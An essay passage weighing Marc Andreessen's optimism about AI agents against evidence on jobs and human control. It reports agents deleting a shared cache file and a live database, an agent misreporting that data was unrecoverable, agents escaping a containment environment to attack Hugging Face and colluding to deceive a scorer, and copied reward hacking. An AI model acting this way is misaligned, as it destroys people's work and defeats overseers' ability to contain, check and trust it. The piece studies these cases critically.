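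Some of George's other evidence is weaker. He reports that companies mention augmentation about eight times as often as substitution on earnings calls, but executives have an obvious reason to prefer talking about augmentation, whatever they plan to do. He also counts the construction workers who build data centers among the jobs AI has created. These jobs are real and numerous, but they come from the building boom and would exist even if agents running in those data centers later replaced every bookkeeper.

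Software is a better test, because agents are already good at much of the work. George finds that software development jobs have been increasing since the start of 2025, which is what Andreessen would expect if demand for software is elastic enough. But George says it's too soon to credit AI. Job postings for developers were still below their pre-pandemic level when he wrote, though he says they will pass it in less than two years at the current rate.

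National statistics can't settle the question either. Productivity, or output per hour of work, rises when companies buy better machines of any kind and when low-output businesses close. Labor's share of national income can fall because profits or rents rose for reasons unrelated to AI. To isolate AI's effect, researchers need to compare similar workers who differ mainly in how much of their work AI can do.

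The clearest sign of trouble is in entry-level jobs. George reports that teams at Stanford, the Dallas Fed and the Census Bureau compared jobs by their exposure to AI and all found, to varying degrees, that entry-level jobs with high exposure have become harder to get. Some of the teams also found that entry-level jobs grew where AI augments the worker. This is roughly what we would expect if the effect depends on whether employers use AI to augment workers or to automate their work.

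George replies that hiring has been weak for other reasons. He also says that unemployment among young software engineers has since returned to its trend, which he takes to mean that those who lost jobs found others. That's somewhat reassuring, but the unemployment rate would be the same whether they found other programming jobs or now wait tables. Even a small loss of beginners' jobs could matter later, because most people learn to judge work by first doing the simpler parts of it. A company that gives those parts to agents may eventually struggle to find anyone who can tell whether the agents did them well.

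## Do people stay in control of agents?

Being able to judge an agent's work isn't much use unless someone can also correct the agent or stop it. Andreessen's reason for not worrying about this, in his 2023 essay for a16z, comes down to four steps:

1. Animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution prepared them to.
2. AI didn't evolve and isn't alive.
3. So AI has no goals and doesn't want anything.
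4. So AI won't turn on the people who own it.

He calls the opposite view a "category error" and says that AI won't come alive "any more than your toaster will".

The first two steps are close enough to true, but the third doesn't follow from them, because evolution is only one way a thing can get a goal. A thermostat isn't alive and presumably feels nothing about the temperature, yet it switches the boiler on and off to keep a room at 20 degrees, whether or not we call that a goal.

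Christoph Janz, a venture capitalist like Andreessen, was one of several critics of the argument in 2023. In Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, he agreed with everything Andreessen had written about the benefits of AI, but said the sentence about AI not wanting anything contained many questionable assumptions. He also complained that Andreessen psychoanalyzed worried researchers instead of answering them. That complaint is fair, though Janz mostly pointed to those researchers' arguments and added few of his own.

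Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar, annotated Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* and accused him of a "bait and switch". Andreessen describes the AI tutor as infinitely patient and compassionate, but treats AI as only code when he discusses danger. Jacobs saw no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, but he thought Andreessen had given no good reason for ruling it out.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputed the last step. He pointed out that the people who built the Chernobyl power station didn't want it to melt down. The reactor had no motives, and people designed, owned and operated it, so those facts can't guarantee control.

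What AI wants matters less with agents, because an agent may choose steps that nobody would have approved.

### How a harmless goal leads to a harmful step

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, where programmers store compiled files to avoid compiling them again. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

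An agent told to free up disk space could list the files by size, find one far bigger than the rest, and delete it because that frees more space than any other single command. Checking whether anyone needed the file would take extra steps, and the answer might rule out the quickest solution. The person who set the task asked only for more space, but also wanted other people's work left unharmed.

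A team that loses a cached file loses some time, but the same pattern would be much worse with patient records, or if the obstacle were a person. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so avoiding the off switch would help it achieve that goal, and almost any other. An agent wouldn't need to hate anyone or fear death to do this, but whether a real one would do it depends on how its developers trained it.

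### The paperclip argument

In the best-known version of this worry, someone tells a superintelligent AI to make paperclips, and it turns everything on Earth into paperclips. When Ben Thompson asked about this story in their Stratechery interview, Andreessen replied that it contradicts itself, because the AI has to be brilliant enough to evade every control, build its own chips and manipulate people, yet so stupid that it only wants paperclips.

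People who take the story seriously say the two are compatible because intelligence and goals are independent, which they call orthogonality. Thompson pointed out that Andreessen seemed to rely on a version of this idea himself. The AI Andreessen described would be more intelligent than humans but have no will or drive, because it hadn't evolved to have any.

Andreessen didn't really answer that. He compared orthogonality to the Marxist theory of false consciousness and said it requires AI to behave unlike any normal person or thing. But he himself argues that AI is safe because it won't behave like the people and animals we know.

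As evidence, Andreessen said that doomers claim the AI would be incapable of moral reasoning, and that anyone can disprove this by having a moral argument with a chatbot. This counts against the simplest version of the doom scenario, in which an AI turns people into paperclips without understanding that they would object. But it doesn't show that a system that can discuss right and wrong will act on what it says. When the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about tests in which they had attempted to cheat, they didn't consistently acknowledge the attempts. They described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, though AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules.

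Thompson also asked Andreessen what testable hypothesis supported his position and what would change his mind. "We have these systems today," Andreessen said. "Are they seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth?" Thompson mentioned his strange encounter with Sydney, the early Bing chatbot. Andreessen laughed and moved on to a meme about a monster from outer space that can't understand a human who isn't scared of it and just asks it to write an email.

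No AI has declared itself emperor, so Andreessen's test, taken literally, still favors him. But in July 2026, Faisal reports, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped the offline environment meant to contain them and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also broken into companies from supposedly secure environments. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British safety evaluation had found agents from both companies taking unauthorized actions online.

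These agents were nowhere near superintelligent, but they were clever enough to get past controls. The ones in ExploitGym apparently did so for a test score, a goal not much more important than making paperclips. Andreessen had thought it absurd that an AI could be that clever and still pursue such a trivial goal. His test is also a poor one to wait for, because it would be too late to change anything once an AI had made itself emperor.

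### How often agents misbehave

The most famous failure in ordinary use came in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who runs the software founders' community SaaStr, was building an app with a Replit coding agent. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

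*Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, including 622 of destructive actions. An AI classifier rated almost 80% of the incidents as negligible or minor and 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and we can't tell how often agents misbehave without knowing how many tasks they completed in the same period.

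Controlled tests do give rates. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results for 20 models in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here means tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Each model went through 25 scenarios several times, and Gray Swan averaged the share of runs in which it cheated:

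| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table gives Andreessen some support. He told Thompson that AI contains what people design into it, and some developers are evidently much better than others at designing cheating out. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The true figure for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, but even 7.8% would be an improvement.

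These rates don't predict how often a customer's agent will cheat at work. To measure cheating, researchers need tasks where it is possible, and many everyday tasks offer no tempting shortcut. But a real job may run for days and give an agent many more chances to cheat, and an agent might behave better if it recognizes a test. The rates also depend on which test is used. AISI counts as cheating any action that breaks a task's rules or goes outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%.

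Even a low rate matters to someone with many agents. If the programmer Andreessen described to Joe Rogan ran a thousand bots on tasks like Gray Swan's, about eight would cheat if they ran on GPT-6.2 Astra and about 41 if they ran on Claude Fable 5.2, and the programmer wouldn't know which ones.

### Losing control without any disobedience

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop what AI systems do, and that didn't happen in any of these cases. Lemkin got his data back, and Replit changed its product. The attack on Hugging Face came closer, because the agents got out of an environment built to contain them. But people could still investigate the attack and change their defenses. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

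People could also lose control while every agent does as it's told. Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to care what people want. Competition speeds this up, since a company or country that insists on slower human decisions falls behind. The effects also spread from one area to another. For instance, companies that get rich from AI can lobby for laws that suit them, and a state funded by taxes on those companies depends less on its voters' wages.

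Suppose one bank lets agents approve loans in seconds, and its rivals have to follow. The regulator can't read millions of decisions, so it buys agents to check the banks' agents. Ten years later, a minister wants people to review loans again. She has the legal power to switch the agents off, but in practice she can't use it, because hardly anyone knows how to review loans and lending would stop for months while people learned.

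This could happen, but Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on incentives, not on measurements of something already under way. The argument is weakest where governments can stop competitors from racing to replace people. Airlines would save money with one pilot in the cockpit, but regulators require two on large passenger jets, so no airline loses business to a rival by complying. Such rules are much harder to keep when the competitors are countries, especially at war. The outcome also depends a lot on whether people keep the skills and staff they'd need to take decisions back.

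In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued in public about how many decisions people should hand over to AI. Axios reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think humanity should do so in many cases. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

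In Newsweek, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that an AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, is different from one that governs society. Axios stood by its story.

Amodei's distinction is clear enough for a car. It's harder to apply to the bank, where each loan approval is a task but together they help determine who can buy a house. Everyone in this dispute could sincerely oppose government by AI and still sell agents that take over those decisions one at a time.

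### Rogue spreadsheets

Andreessen gave his fullest reply on agents in October 2026, in *Let Chaos Reign, and Then Rein In Chaos* (Andreessen, 2026), where he wrote about a new business product from Replit. a16z has funded Replit, whose agent had deleted Lemkin's database. He quotes Masad, who says most agents now run with whatever passwords and data someone gave them: "Nobody decided what they could touch, and nobody can see what they did."

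Andreessen agrees but isn't worried. He argues that important technologies usually cause chaos when they first arrive at work. In the early 1980s, employees wanted personal computers so badly that they falsely listed them as typewriters or desks on procurement forms. Then came "rogue spreadsheets", full of formula errors that only their authors could untangle. When email arrived, some companies considered requiring a manager's approval for every message. In each case, businesses kept the technology and built what he calls a habitat around it. For spreadsheets, that meant locked cells, version histories, standard formulas, audits, and rules about who could see which data.

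This is a much better argument than the one about toasters, because he now describes control as something a company has to set up and admits that many haven't. Permissions would also have prevented the deletion of Lemkin's database, since an agent can't delete live data it has no access to.

The comparison with spreadsheets fails because an agent can make a mistake and act on it within the same second. A bad formula in a spreadsheet does no harm until someone reads the total and acts on it, which gives that person a chance to notice the error. Permissions also can't remove powers that the job requires. The agent clearing the build cache had to be able to delete files, and no simple rule could have identified the ones another team still needed. The ExploitGym agents got past the limits on where they could go.

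Auditing has a different weakness when agents work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see one another's submissions. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, most cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it, but even when an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

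An auditor who catches a cheat and leaves it where other agents can see it may therefore spread the problem. Vaid's results suggest that some practices that work for human staff, such as letting everyone see what was rejected and why, could backfire with agents. They don't show that habitats are hopeless, because the obvious remedy, removing rejected work from the shared record, is the kind of access rule Andreessen has in mind.

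### Control as ordinary engineering

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make a more careful case for the same optimism in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that people can limit a system's power even when they can't be sure of its goals, so their case doesn't depend on AI having none. People can do this with methods engineers already use: giving each program only the access it needs, monitoring it, and building in fail-safes that halt it when something looks wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI in this way.

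They also have a better answer to the paperclip story than Andreessen's. An AI that took instructions so literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. Companies don't want agents that wreck their databases, so the market and regulators will demand more reliable ones. The Replit case fits this well, since a small disaster embarrassed the company, which then added a safeguard.

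It works less well for failures that customers don't see. People will notice if an agent deletes a database, but an agent that quietly games a test may look like the most productive one in the company, and its owner may give it more access. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach also needs companies to keep paying for oversight as agents get faster, and if Branwen is right about bottlenecks, many will be tempted to cut it. Their plan for staying in control is reasonable, but it depends on firms and governments carrying it out.

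### Choosing to build a tool

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, wants almost exactly the kind of tool that Andreessen described in 2023. But he thinks the industry is moving away from it and that people will get it only if they choose to build it. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI, and he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to work on it. One part would develop theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with estimates of its confidence. Neither part would have a goal to pursue in the world.

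Branwen would object that agents will outcompete it. Someone could also turn it into an agent fairly easily, by asking again and again which action would best achieve some goal and having another program carry out the answers. Bengio's partial solution is to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for the agents that companies build anyway. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if

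P(harm | action, situation) > *t*

where *t* is a limit that people choose.

In the build cache, the guardrail would estimate the chance that another team still needed the 9,100 MB file. If the company had set *t* at 1%, even a small chance would stop the deletion until somebody checked. At 30%, the work would go faster, but teams would sometimes lose files. The guardrail's estimates would also have to be accurate, including for actions unlike any it had encountered before. A manager who got tired of the interruptions could also raise *t*.
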